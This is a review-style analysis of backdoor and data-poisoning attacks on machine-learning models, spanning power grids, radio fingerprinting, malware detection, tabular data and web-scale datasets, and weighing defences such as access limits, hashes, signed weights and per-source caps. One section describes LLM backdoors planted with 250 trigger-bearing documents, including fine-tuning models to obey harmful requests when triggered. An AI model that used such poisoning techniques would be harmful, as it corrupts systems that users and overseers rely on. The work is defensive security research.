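A power grid is a cyber-physical system, meaning that computers monitor and control its physical equipment. Its controllers keep the voltage within a safe range, typically 95% to 105% of its intended value. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) built a model that detects when and where the voltage leaves this range, then planted a backdoor in it.

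They used simulated data, which they say researchers often have to do because the real systems are in critical infrastructure such as substations and nuclear plants. They generated it with OpenDSS, a program that simulates electricity distribution, and the IEEE 123-bus test feeder, a standard model of a distribution network. They simulated normal operation, as well as overvoltages and voltage drops at every bus (a connection point in the network).

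The detector works somewhat like CLIP. One part turns a snapshot of the network into a numerical description, another does the same for a sentence describing the network's state, and the detector picks the sentence that matches best. Jean and Kuniyilh took the sentence encoder from CLIP itself, but they needed a different encoder for the measurements, one designed for networks of connected points.

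The attacker plants the backdoor with a second network, the trigger generator, which makes small changes to a snapshot. The attacker passes some of the no-fault snapshots through it and keeps their true labels, so this is a clean-label attack. The generator and the detector train together, each adjusting to the other. Later, when the attacker passes a snapshot of a real fault through the generator, the detector classifies it as no-fault.

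The backdoor lowered the detector's accuracy on clean data from 87% to 84%, averaged over several poisoning rates and target classes. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) on triggered faults fell further as the poisoning rate rose. Jean and Kuniyilh conclude that the attack succeeds even at the lowest rate they tried, 10%. They do not report ASRs, so their results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

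The highest poisoning rate they tried was 40%, but even 10% requires extensive write access. For the pump above, it would mean altering 52,560 readings, more than five weeks of data. By contrast, Chen and colleagues needed about 50 samples among 600,000 for their face-recognition attack. A visitor who tampers with one sensor for an afternoon could not come close to 10%, but a supplier whose device passes on all the plant's readings could.

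The attacker in this study also needs more than write access to the data. Jean and Kuniyilh assume that some of the grid's nodes are compromised, and that the attacker partly knows the model's design and either takes part in training or learns the model's loss during training. Someone in that position can already read the data, so the experiment does not test whether secrecy would stop an outsider.

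It does show how an outsider might begin, because the simulator and the test feeder are available to anyone. But the test feeder is not a copy of any particular company's grid. To imitate a real one, the attacker would need to know its layout, line properties and controller settings. A trigger prepared on clean simulated voltages might also fail on noisy measured ones. Jean and Kuniyilh trained and tested on the same simulated network, so their results do not show how much less effective the attack would be on a real grid.

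### Radio-frequency fingerprinting

No two radio transmitters are exactly alike, even if they share a design, because manufacturing leaves small flaws in their circuits. These flaws slightly distort the signal, and an AI model can learn to recognise each device by its distortion. Network owners can use this "fingerprint" to check a device's identity.

*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on owners who download a general pretrained model of radio signals and add a classifier for their own devices. The attacker retrains a clean copy of the model and republishes it as an improved version. Zhao and colleagues consider it implausible that such an attacker could get the owner's signals or device labels, so their attacker builds a substitute dataset from unlabelled recordings released by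 open projects.

The attack resembles the one by Lv, Yue and colleagues, who kept a copy's outputs close to the clean model's, but here the attacker doesn't know which classes the finished system will have. The attacker therefore links each trigger $t_j$ to a fixed set of output features $e_j$ instead of a class:

$$\min_{f'}\;\sum_{x\in D_c}\big\|f'(x)-f(x)\big\|^2+\sum_{x\in D_p}\big\|f'(x+t_j)-e_j\big\|^2$$

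Here $f$ is the clean model, $f'$ is the backdoored one, and $D_c$ and $D_p$ are the clean and poisoned parts of the substitute data. Any classifier the owner later adds must assign $e_j$ to one of the owner's devices. The attacker cannot predict which, so the team used eight triggers and spread the triggers' output features widely, hoping to reach eight different devices. Each trigger was a short burst of random noise.

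The team tested nine pretrained models on five datasets covering two radio protocols, Wi-Fi and LoRa (a long-range, low-power protocol for small devices). The table gives the range across the nine models.

| Dataset | Protocol | Devices | Triggered signals misidentified | Misidentified by pure guessing | Devices reached by eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | Wi-Fi | 16 | 90.8–93.8% | 93.8% | 2–8 |
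| WiSig | Wi-Fi | 130 | 89.7–98.8% | 99.2% | 5–8 |
| CORES | Wi-Fi | 58 | 87.3–97.3% | 98.3% | 3–8 |
| NetSTAR | LoRa | 10 | 72.8–89.5% | 90% | 3–7 |
| The team's own | LoRa | 10 | 89.4–90.8% | 90% | 3–5 |

These figures count any wrong answer as a success, so they are not comparable with the ASRs elsewhere. With ten equally common devices, a perfect backdoor that made the model name the same device every time would score 90%, the same as guessing, because the model would still be right whenever that device was transmitting. By that standard, the attack almost completely disabled identification on most datasets. The exception was NetSTAR, where some models still recognised more than a quarter of the triggered signals. The protocol does not explain this, because the team's own LoRa dataset also had ten devices and gave consistently high figures.

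Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most cases and by 5.5 points in the worst case. The attack also still worked in most cases after the owner fine-tuned part of the model on clean data.

This is less useful to an attacker who wants to pass off one device as another, because the owner's labels determine which device each trigger imitates. Without those labels, the attacker can disrupt identification but cannot choose the result in advance.

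"Data-free" is also too strong. Zhao and colleagues used substitute data from different devices and recording conditions than the victim's, but drew the data for all stages from the same group of collections. The substitute signals may have come from the same laboratory as the victim's, and even from the same model of Wi-Fi card. In an early check, signals from two different datasets were far apart in raw form but overlapped after a pretrained model processed them. This suggests that less similar signals might also work, but the check covered only six devices, so the evidence is weak.

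Buying the same kind of device helps an attacker in some cases. The CORES and WiSig recordings come from commercial Wi-Fi cards, and both LoRa datasets come from commercial Pycom boards. An identical card produces the right kind of signal but has its own fingerprint. That is enough for an attacker who only needs typical signals to retrain a model, but not for one who needs a particular device's fingerprint.

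### Malware detection

Makers of antivirus software cannot keep their training data private, because much of it comes from the public. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who exploits the shared feeds to which anyone can submit files. Security companies rely on these feeds because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, including many kinds of harmless software. Several existing antivirus programs label each file, so the attacker cannot choose the labels and has to use a clean-label attack.

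The trigger is a combination of values for certain features of a file, such as its size or number of sections. To choose this combination, the attacker trains a surrogate model and calculates how strongly each feature pushes the model's decisions towards "harmless" or "malicious". The attacker then adds the trigger to harmless programs and submits them. A detector trained on these files learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, so the attacker can add it to malware to avoid detection.

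The team tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files. When the attacker had full knowledge and poisoned 1% of the training files (6,000), more than 97% of the malware carrying the trigger got past a detector based on decision trees. The team then restricted the attacker in several ways.

| Restriction on the attacker | Poisoning rate | Triggered malware that got through |
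|---|---|---|
| Has only 20% of the training data | 1% | About 4 points less than with all of it |
| Must use a surrogate of a different design | 1% | About 82% |
| Can change only 17 features and must use a different surrogate | Not stated | 45% |
| All of these, with a less conspicuous trigger | 1% | About 11% |
| All of these, with a less conspicuous trigger | 4% | About 40% |

The 17 features are those the team could change in real Windows programs without breaking them. Restricting the attacker to these features seems to have weakened the attack far more than restricting its data, which alone lowered the figure by only about four points. The two lowest figures come from attacks that combined every restriction with a more cautious way of choosing the trigger, so the effect of the missing data cannot be isolated from them.

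A fifth of the EMBER malware dataset is still 120,000 files. Suciu and colleagues ran a malware experiment without a trigger, in which an attacker with a tenth of the training apps succeeded about half as often as one with full knowledge. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker a similarly small share of the data, but studies a backdoor attack.

Jigsaw Puzzle relies on malware authors having little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. Its trigger is meant to work only on the author's own malware family, a group of related programs. This selectivity leaves a fainter trace in the detector. The author already has the best possible data on that family, but also needs examples of other people's malware and of harmless apps to keep the trigger from working on other malware. Yang and colleagues name AndroZoo, a public collection of Android apps, as a possible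 source.

The researchers collected 149,534 apps from AndroZoo and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 harmless apps. For three malware families, they varied how much of the training set the attacker could use to design the trigger.

| Malware family | All training data | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 90.6% | 49.4% |

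With a tenth of the data, about 10,000 apps, the attack worked almost as well for one family but only half as well for another. Three families are too few to explain the difference. Part of the decline for the Leadbolt family may come from its trigger, which had 18 features with all the data, 4 with 20% of it and 6 with 10%.

Both malware studies gave the restricted attacker a sample of the victim's own training set, so they measure the effect of having less data but not of having different data. A real outsider would collect files independently, perhaps months before or after the victim did, and malware changes quickly. Yang and colleagues split their apps at random instead of by date to keep such changes out of their results.

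Even so, malware detection is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. Outsiders can download large labelled collections, and the target class consists of ordinary harmless software. Severi and colleagues note that companies may also train on small private sets of vetted files. These would make the training data less predictable, but the rest comes from feeds the attacker can contribute to.

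### Tables and CatBack

Factories keep many of their records in tables, and so do banks and insurers. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, designed a backdoor attack for tables that contain both numbers and categories. An attacker can increase a temperature slightly, but there is no such thing as a slight increase in an alarm code. CatBack gets round this by turning each category into a number based on how often it occurs:

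$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}$$

Here $c$ is the number of rows with that category and $c_{\max}$ is the number with the most common category. If a table has 500 rows from the day shift, 101 from the night shift and 1 from a holiday shift, the shifts become 0, 0.8 and 1. A small adjustment separates categories that occur equally often. The attacker can then use a surrogate model to optimise one trigger across all the columns, and convert the numbers back into categories.

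In the main experiments, the attacker had the whole training set and used false labels. In a further test, the attacker had only 10% of the data. The table compares the ASRs with those of a BadNets trigger, which here consists of random but valid values in some columns. Each cell gives the range over four models at a poisoning rate of 2%.

| Dataset | Rows | BadNets | CatBack, all data | CatBack, 10% of data |
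|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 73.0–99.7% | 88.2–100% | 52.4–82.7% |
| Census income | 32,561 | 53.0–100% | 93.4–99.6% | 88.2–95.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 99.9–100% | 95.2–100% | 99.4–99.9% |
| Forest cover | 588,892 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 11,000,000 | 100% | 99.9–100% | 99.5–100% |

On the three large datasets, losing 90% of the data made almost no difference. Random values worked just as well there as calculated ones, so the attacker hardly needed a good trigger. Tajalli and colleagues, however, take this result to mean that the attacker could still calculate one.

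The small datasets are more informative and closer to what a single plant might have. On the bank data, a trigger prepared on a tenth of the rows (about 1,100) did worse than random values against all four models. If the 2% poisoning rate applied only to the attacker's share of the data, some of the loss would come from having fewer poisoned rows. On the census data, CatBack with a tenth of the rows still beat random values against three of the four models.

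Only about 0.2% of the rows in the credit card data are frauds, an imbalance also found in many fault records. At a 2% poisoning rate, an attacker who wanted transactions classified as fraud would add about ten rows falsely labelled as fraud for every real fraud. An engineer who found ten times the usual number of faults in a machine's records would probably investigate.

In all these tests the attacker knew the table's columns. Attackers who target image models can take the equivalent knowledge for granted, because every colour photograph consists of the same kind of pixels. A factory's table may have columns and codes that nobody outside the company has seen, and an outsider can't put a trigger in a column they don't know about. In the malware tests by Suciu and colleagues, hidden features also hampered StingRay most clearly. Hiding what it measures may therefore protect a plant better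 than hiding the measured values.

### Buying, simulating or downloading similar data

An outsider without access to a plant's records might buy the same device and record their own data, simulate the process, or find a public benchmark that resembles it. The table compares the four fields on these three options.

| Field | Buy the same device? | Simulate the process? | Find a similar public benchmark? |
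|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid faults | Single components, but not a grid | Yes, if they know the grid's layout and settings | Standard test networks, but not the victim's own |
| Radio fingerprinting | Yes, but with a different fingerprint | Difficult, because the fingerprint comes from accidental flaws | Yes, for Wi-Fi and LoRa |
| Malware detection | Not needed, since files can be copied | Not needed | Yes, with hundreds of thousands of files |
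| Plant records in tables | The machine, but not its history | Sometimes, if the process is well understood | Tables on other subjects, with other columns |

The options for surrogate data work better when the victim's data describes a mass-produced thing, such as a program or a Wi-Fi card, than when it describes one installation and how people have run it. An attacker who buys the same pump as the victim can record its normal vibration within a day. To record faults, they would have to damage the pump or wait for it to develop them, and the recordings might still differ from those of a pump that has run for ten years in a chemical plant.

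None of these studies attacked a model trained on the records of a working plant. Jean and Kuniyilh simulated their grid. Zhao and colleagues used signals from real devices, but these came from research recordings rather than a company's authentication system. The malware files are also real, and security companies train on similar ones, so those results probably carry over best to industry. Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack on a commercial service, Google's AutoML, where it succeeded at least 97% of the time. A real training service can therefore fail to detect the attack, but the test still used the five public tables.

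Benchmarks leave out much of what would hinder an outside attacker. Their columns are named, their faults are labelled, and the attacker's sample comes from the same source as the victim's. In a working plant, sensors drift, engineers replace parts, and operators may record the same fault under different codes. These problems also make the owner's model less reliable.

### The second premise in industry

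The premise that attackers cannot get suitable data is false for malware detection and weak for radio fingerprinting, where outsiders can get signals of the right kind even if they cannot get the owner's. It is more plausible for a model that monitors one plant, especially if the data is a table with private columns or if the attack needs examples of rare faults. Because of secrecy, an outsider may not know even in general terms what data such a plant uses, whereas someone attacking a hospital's X-ray model would.

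A plant owner who keeps records from competitors usually still has to share them with the company that builds and services the plant's equipment. A company that does this for the same turbine at twenty power stations may hold records from all of them, including more faults than any one station has seen. It also knows what the sensors measure and what the codes mean, and its equipment may supply the readings used to train the AI model.

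## Defences that limit what attackers can read or insert

A company that services a plant's turbines can often read the plant's records and add to them. An owner who wants to limit both kinds of access needs a separate set of defences for each, because hiding records from the company does not stop it from adding bad ones.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), offers a way to sort these defences. According to the OECD's policy catalogue (2026), it covers the stages of a model's life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Limiting what attackers can read reduces their knowledge, and limiting what they can insert reduces their capabilities. In a presentation of the new edition, Vassilev listed supply-chain attacks among the additions. Signed model weights defend against some of these attacks.

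| Defence | Step of an attack it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Against reading** | | |
| Credentialed archive | Collecting surrogate data anonymously | Paperwork and delay for honest researchers |
| Secure research environment | Taking a copy of the records away | Slower work on the host's computers |
| Withheld label list | Choosing a target class and finding samples of it | Outsiders cannot interpret the model's answers |
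| Limited model outputs | Using the victim's model to label surrogate data | Users lose confidence scores |
| Differential privacy | Recovering individual records from a released model | Lower accuracy, especially on rare classes |
| **Against writing** | | |
| Vetted contributors | Submitting samples anonymously or with false labels | Contracts and second readings |
| Caps per source | Submitting enough samples | Lost data from specialist centres |
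| Records of origin | Keeping poisoned samples in use after discovery | Record-keeping and some loss of privacy |
| File hashes | Swapping a file after someone has approved it | Rejection of harmless changes |
| Signed weights | Swapping a model on its way to the user | Managing keys |

### Closed datasets that strangers can still write to

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI who could access their data and models. About one in seven worked in healthcare. Of all respondents, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said anyone could. A backdoor attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's inputs, and only 4.7% of respondents gave third parties access to both those inputs and the training data.

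These figures describe access to the final dataset, so they understate the risk of backdoors. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, so outsiders had written part of it. For 10%, public sources supplied more than three-quarters of the data. In addition, 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which exposes them to attacks through the model.

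Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to attackers. They cite a review of 32 backdoor papers, 20 of which altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of survey respondents got a share of their training data in that range from public sources, and most got either very little or a great deal. The criticism is fair for those 20 papers, but it does not apply to attacks such as Narcissus, which poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-10.

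The respondents were mostly in Europe and North America. They described their own systems, so the survey misses any access they did not know about. It also treats employees and clients separately from third parties, so these percentages leave out many insiders. Respondents who knew more about AI security were not measurably more likely to restrict access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more.

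### Defences against reading

Direct tests of these defences against backdoors are hard to find. A good test would attack the same victim with and without access to the protected data. The closest substitutes are experiments that gave the attacker less data, which weakened the attacks by widely varying amounts. In the malware study by Severi and colleagues, an attacker with a fifth of the training data did only about four points worse.

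**Credentialed archives** let only approved users download data. For credentialed collections such as the MIMIC hospital records, PhysioNet requires users to identify themselves, complete training in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement. These requirements deter anonymous attackers and let the archive hold users responsible, but the archive cannot control what users do with the copies they download. BadCLM and BAPLe both used MIMIC data to plant experimental backdoors.

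**Secure research environments** go further by keeping the records on the host's computers. Researchers log in, run their analysis there and ask staff to approve anything they want to take out. An attacker can't take the records, but a surrogate model trained on them might be almost as useful. The protection therefore depends on whether the host lets researchers take trained models out. Researchers also have to put up with queues, limited software and possibly less computing power than they have at their own institutions.

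**Withholding the label list** makes targeted attacks harder. In Zhao and colleagues' study, an attacker who did not know the owner's device labels could disrupt radio identification but could not choose which device the model would name. This defence suits a factory with private fault codes better than a hospital, because a diagnostic product reveals its labels when it reports findings to doctors.

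**Limiting model outputs**, for example by returning only the top answer or capping the number of queries, hinders attackers who use the victim's model to label their surrogate data. It doesn't hinder Narcissus, which makes no such queries, or attackers who poison the first version of a model, since they have nothing to query. Controlling who can submit inputs is more useful because an attacker who cannot deliver the trigger cannot use the backdoor.

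**Differential privacy** limits how much any single record can influence a released model. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. For every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, a model trained with differential privacy reveals little about whether a particular patient was in the data. But it still has to learn what patients with the same disease have in common. An attacker designing a trigger needs those shared features more than any one patient's scan, so differential privacy is a weak defence against model inversion when the attacker wants typical examples of a class.

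The same guarantee also limits the effect of inserted records. If an attacker adds $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and the $\delta$ term grows too. Suppose that training on clean data would produce a model with the attacker's backdoor once in a million runs. Ignoring the $\delta$ term, five poisoned records at $\varepsilon=1$ could raise this to at most about 148 in a million. With 25 records the factor is about 72 billion, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit for 25 records would be about 12 in a million, but such strict privacy usually reduces accuracy a lot. Accuracy falls most for rare diseases, because the model can learn very little from each record and may have only forty records of the disease.

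### Defences against writing

Better evidence supports limiting what attackers can change. When Suciu and colleagues restricted which features an attacker could influence, their triggerless StingRay attack nearly always failed against the data-breach predictor, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

A hospital can accept images only from clinics it has contracts with, and ask a second radiologist to label each image without seeing the clinic's label. Contracts exclude anonymous contributors, and second readings catch most false labels if the condition is easy to recognise. Neither measure stops a contracted clinic from sending clean-label poison. Second readings are also expensive, and radiologists often disagree about difficult cases, where false labels are hardest to spot.

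Records of origin list who supplied each image, when, and from which machine. If a hospital discovers that a clinic is dishonest, it can use these records to remove that clinic's images and retrain the model without discarding the whole archive. The records do not keep poisoned images out, and they may be sensitive, since a clinic's name and a date can help identify a patient with a rare disease.

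Data can also change after it is approved. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and redistributing the pictures would be too expensive or legally risky. Whoever controls an address decides what the next user downloads. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections they studied. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

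Their remedy is to check each download against a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. The maintainer publishes the hash $h_i$ of each original image, and the user's software discards a downloaded image $x_i'$ unless its hash $H(x_i')$ equals $h_i$. Six of the ten collections now publish hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Two older face collections already had hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading those collections never checked the hashes.

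The check prevents this kind of swap completely, but it can discard much of a dataset. One collection had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image or saving it in another format is enough to cause a mismatch. Looser hashes that tolerate small edits would keep more images, but attackers can craft images to fool them.

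Hashing is much easier for a hospital, which stores its own files and has little reason to alter them. It does not help if a scan was already poisoned when it arrived, because a hash only shows that the file has not changed since then.

Datasets that are meant to change need a different defence. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker who edits a page just before it is archived can still get the change into training data. Carlini and colleagues estimate that attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They recommend copying articles in random order, or holding a copy back while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A hospital could hold new contributions for a few weeks before training on them, but the delay helps only if someone checks the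 images in the meantime. General web crawls have neither a trusted original nor a moderator, so neither remedy works for them.

Hashing can be extended to models by signing their weights. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the user can check that the file came from that publisher unaltered. Abbasi and colleagues point out that attacks on weights bypass checks on training data, and call for records of a model's origin and audits of its parameters. They also describe attacks that flip individual bits in a deployed model's memory, which a signature check at download would not detect. Checking a signature takes very little computation, but it doesn't show whether the publisher is trustworthy.

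### Why a cap should be a number

A hospital might cap each clinic's contribution at 1% of the hospital's training data. Whether this works depends on if an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of samples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary public text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

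The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares the 250 documents with a cap of 0.1% per source, calculated as if clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents that a 0.1% cap allows |
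|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of samples $k$, a percentage cap on each source gets weaker as the dataset grows. A source allowed to supply a share $p$ of a dataset of size $N$ can provide all the samples the attack needs once $pN \ge k$. With a fixed limit of $c$ samples per source, the attacker needs at least $k/c$ sources, whatever the dataset's size.

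The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hospital does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. The pattern also held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

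There are good reasons not to treat 250 as a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and documents full of random words should be fairly easy to filter out. In a separate experiment in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also did not study image classifiers, where the number can be far lower, as with Narcissus, which needed three photographs on PubFig.

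A fixed cap also depends on vetting, because it fails if one attacker can pose as many sources, as with DarkFed's fake participants. It can also restrict the most valuable contributor, since a limit of ten images would discard most of what a national centre for a rare disease could supply. Reviewing anything above the limit more closely might work better than rejecting it.

### Whether secrecy hurts the attacker more

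Defenders also need clean reference data, and some need much more of it than an attacker does. This casts doubt on the third premise of the argument for closed data, which is that closing it hurts the attacker more than the defender.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model on a dataset the authority supplies. The authority then tests the model for a semantic backdoor, which natural images of an unexpected kind activate. For example, a backdoored model that recognises animals and vehicles classifies fruit as horses. Because these images contain no added pattern to look for, the authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models and checks how far the company's model differs from the clean ones.

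The team measured performance with Youden's $J$, the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus one. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. On models trained to resist small changes to their inputs, the detector scored 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, when it compared the models' responses on the dataset's own test images. With random noise in place of those images, it scored 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on Imagenette. A score of 0.29 means 18 correct decisions out of 28, which could easily be luck. Even with noise, the authority needed the clean training set for its 28 reference models.

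When some of the backdoored models came from a company that tried to hide its tampering, the best score was 0.72, or 43 correct decisions out of 50. Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about a hundred times the resources needed to train one model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the test task stays secret.

They say the method does not suit services built on the provider's private data, because the authority could not train the reference models. That rules out a hospital model trained on a closed archive. Giving the authority the archive would not fully solve the problem, because the authority would have to trust the hospital's assurance that the data was clean. If a clinic had already poisoned the archive, the supposedly clean reference models would carry the same backdoor. Detection would also be less reliable if the service withheld the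 model's raw scores, because the detector's most reliable measure uses them.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on who is attacking and who is defending. Secrecy helps a hospital defend itself against an outsider, because the hospital still has its own records. It helps the attacker when a member of staff attacks and an outside auditor defends. A hospital that buys a model from another hospital is in much the same position as the auditor. It may lack the clean labelled images needed for DePLe, the repair method tested by Khan and colleagues.

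Supporters of restricted access can reply that a hospital can let an auditor into a secure environment while keeping everyone else out. This is the best answer to the auditing problem, but it requires the hospital to cooperate, and the auditor would still need some images from a source the hospital does not control.

### The cost to medical research

Hospitals have to restrict most identifiable patient records for privacy reasons, whatever the effect on backdoors. The security argument therefore matters mainly for data they could lawfully release, such as scans with the names removed.

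Closing public medical image collections would be more likely to hurt honest researchers than attackers. Developers need images from several hospitals to find out whether a model fails on unfamiliar scanners, and small research groups can rarely negotiate an agreement with each hospital. Closing the collections would also hinder research on backdoors. Feng, Ma and colleagues used public collections to test FIBA, and Nikulins and colleagues used them to test pen-mark triggers. Defenders learned about both weaknesses from this work.

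Nobody seems to have compared the harm that closing datasets does to research with the number of attacks it prevents. The case for closure is strongest for linked patient histories and rare diseases, but researchers in these fields also have the fewest alternatives, so supervised access makes more sense than complete closure.

### One hospital model under three regimes

Suppose a hospital group trains a chest X-ray classifier on 20,000 images from its own archive and ten partner clinics. An uncommon lung disease appears in 400 of the images, and an attacker wants the model to report that disease whenever a trigger is present. The number of poisoned images needed for X-rays is unknown, so this example assumes that 25 are enough, the number Narcissus used on CIFAR-10.

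Under the open regime, anyone can download the images and labels. The restricted regime lets only staff and approved researchers read them, but clinics upload images as before. The third regime keeps those restrictions and also checks what clinics upload. A second radiologist relabels every image, and the hospital records its origin and hash. A clinic that sends more than ten images of one disease must also provide the original scanner files and case notes for each image beyond the tenth.

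| | Open data | Restricted data | Restricted data with verified contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider prepare a trigger? | Yes, on the hospital's own images | Yes, on public X-rays, if they can find enough of the disease | As under restricted data |
| Can one clinic add 25 images with false labels? | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Can one clinic add 25 poisoned images with true labels? | Yes | Yes | Only if 15 of them pass the closer review |
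| Can a backdoored base model get in? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the hospital also vets the model |
| Can an outside auditor train reference models? | Yes | No | Only with supervised access |
| Who can use the data for research? | Anyone | Approved researchers | Approved researchers |

Restricting access to the data mainly hinders the outsider, who loses 400 examples of the disease and may struggle to replace them. It does little to stop a dishonest clinic, which can still upload images with an arbitrary trigger and false labels, as in BadNets.

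Verification removes that easy option. If the second radiologist caught nine in ten false labels, the clinic would have to submit about 250 mislabelled images to get 25 through, which is more than half the size of the disease class. A 1% cap would have helped little, since it allows each clinic 200 images. With the limit of ten, a clinic can avoid the closer review only if two others join in.

The clinic can then only use a clean-label attack, which requires a well-designed trigger and genuine examples of the disease. It may have treated only a few such patients, and it can't get other cases from the closed archive. Restricting who can read the archive is therefore much more effective against a dishonest clinic when the hospital also checks the data the clinic submits.
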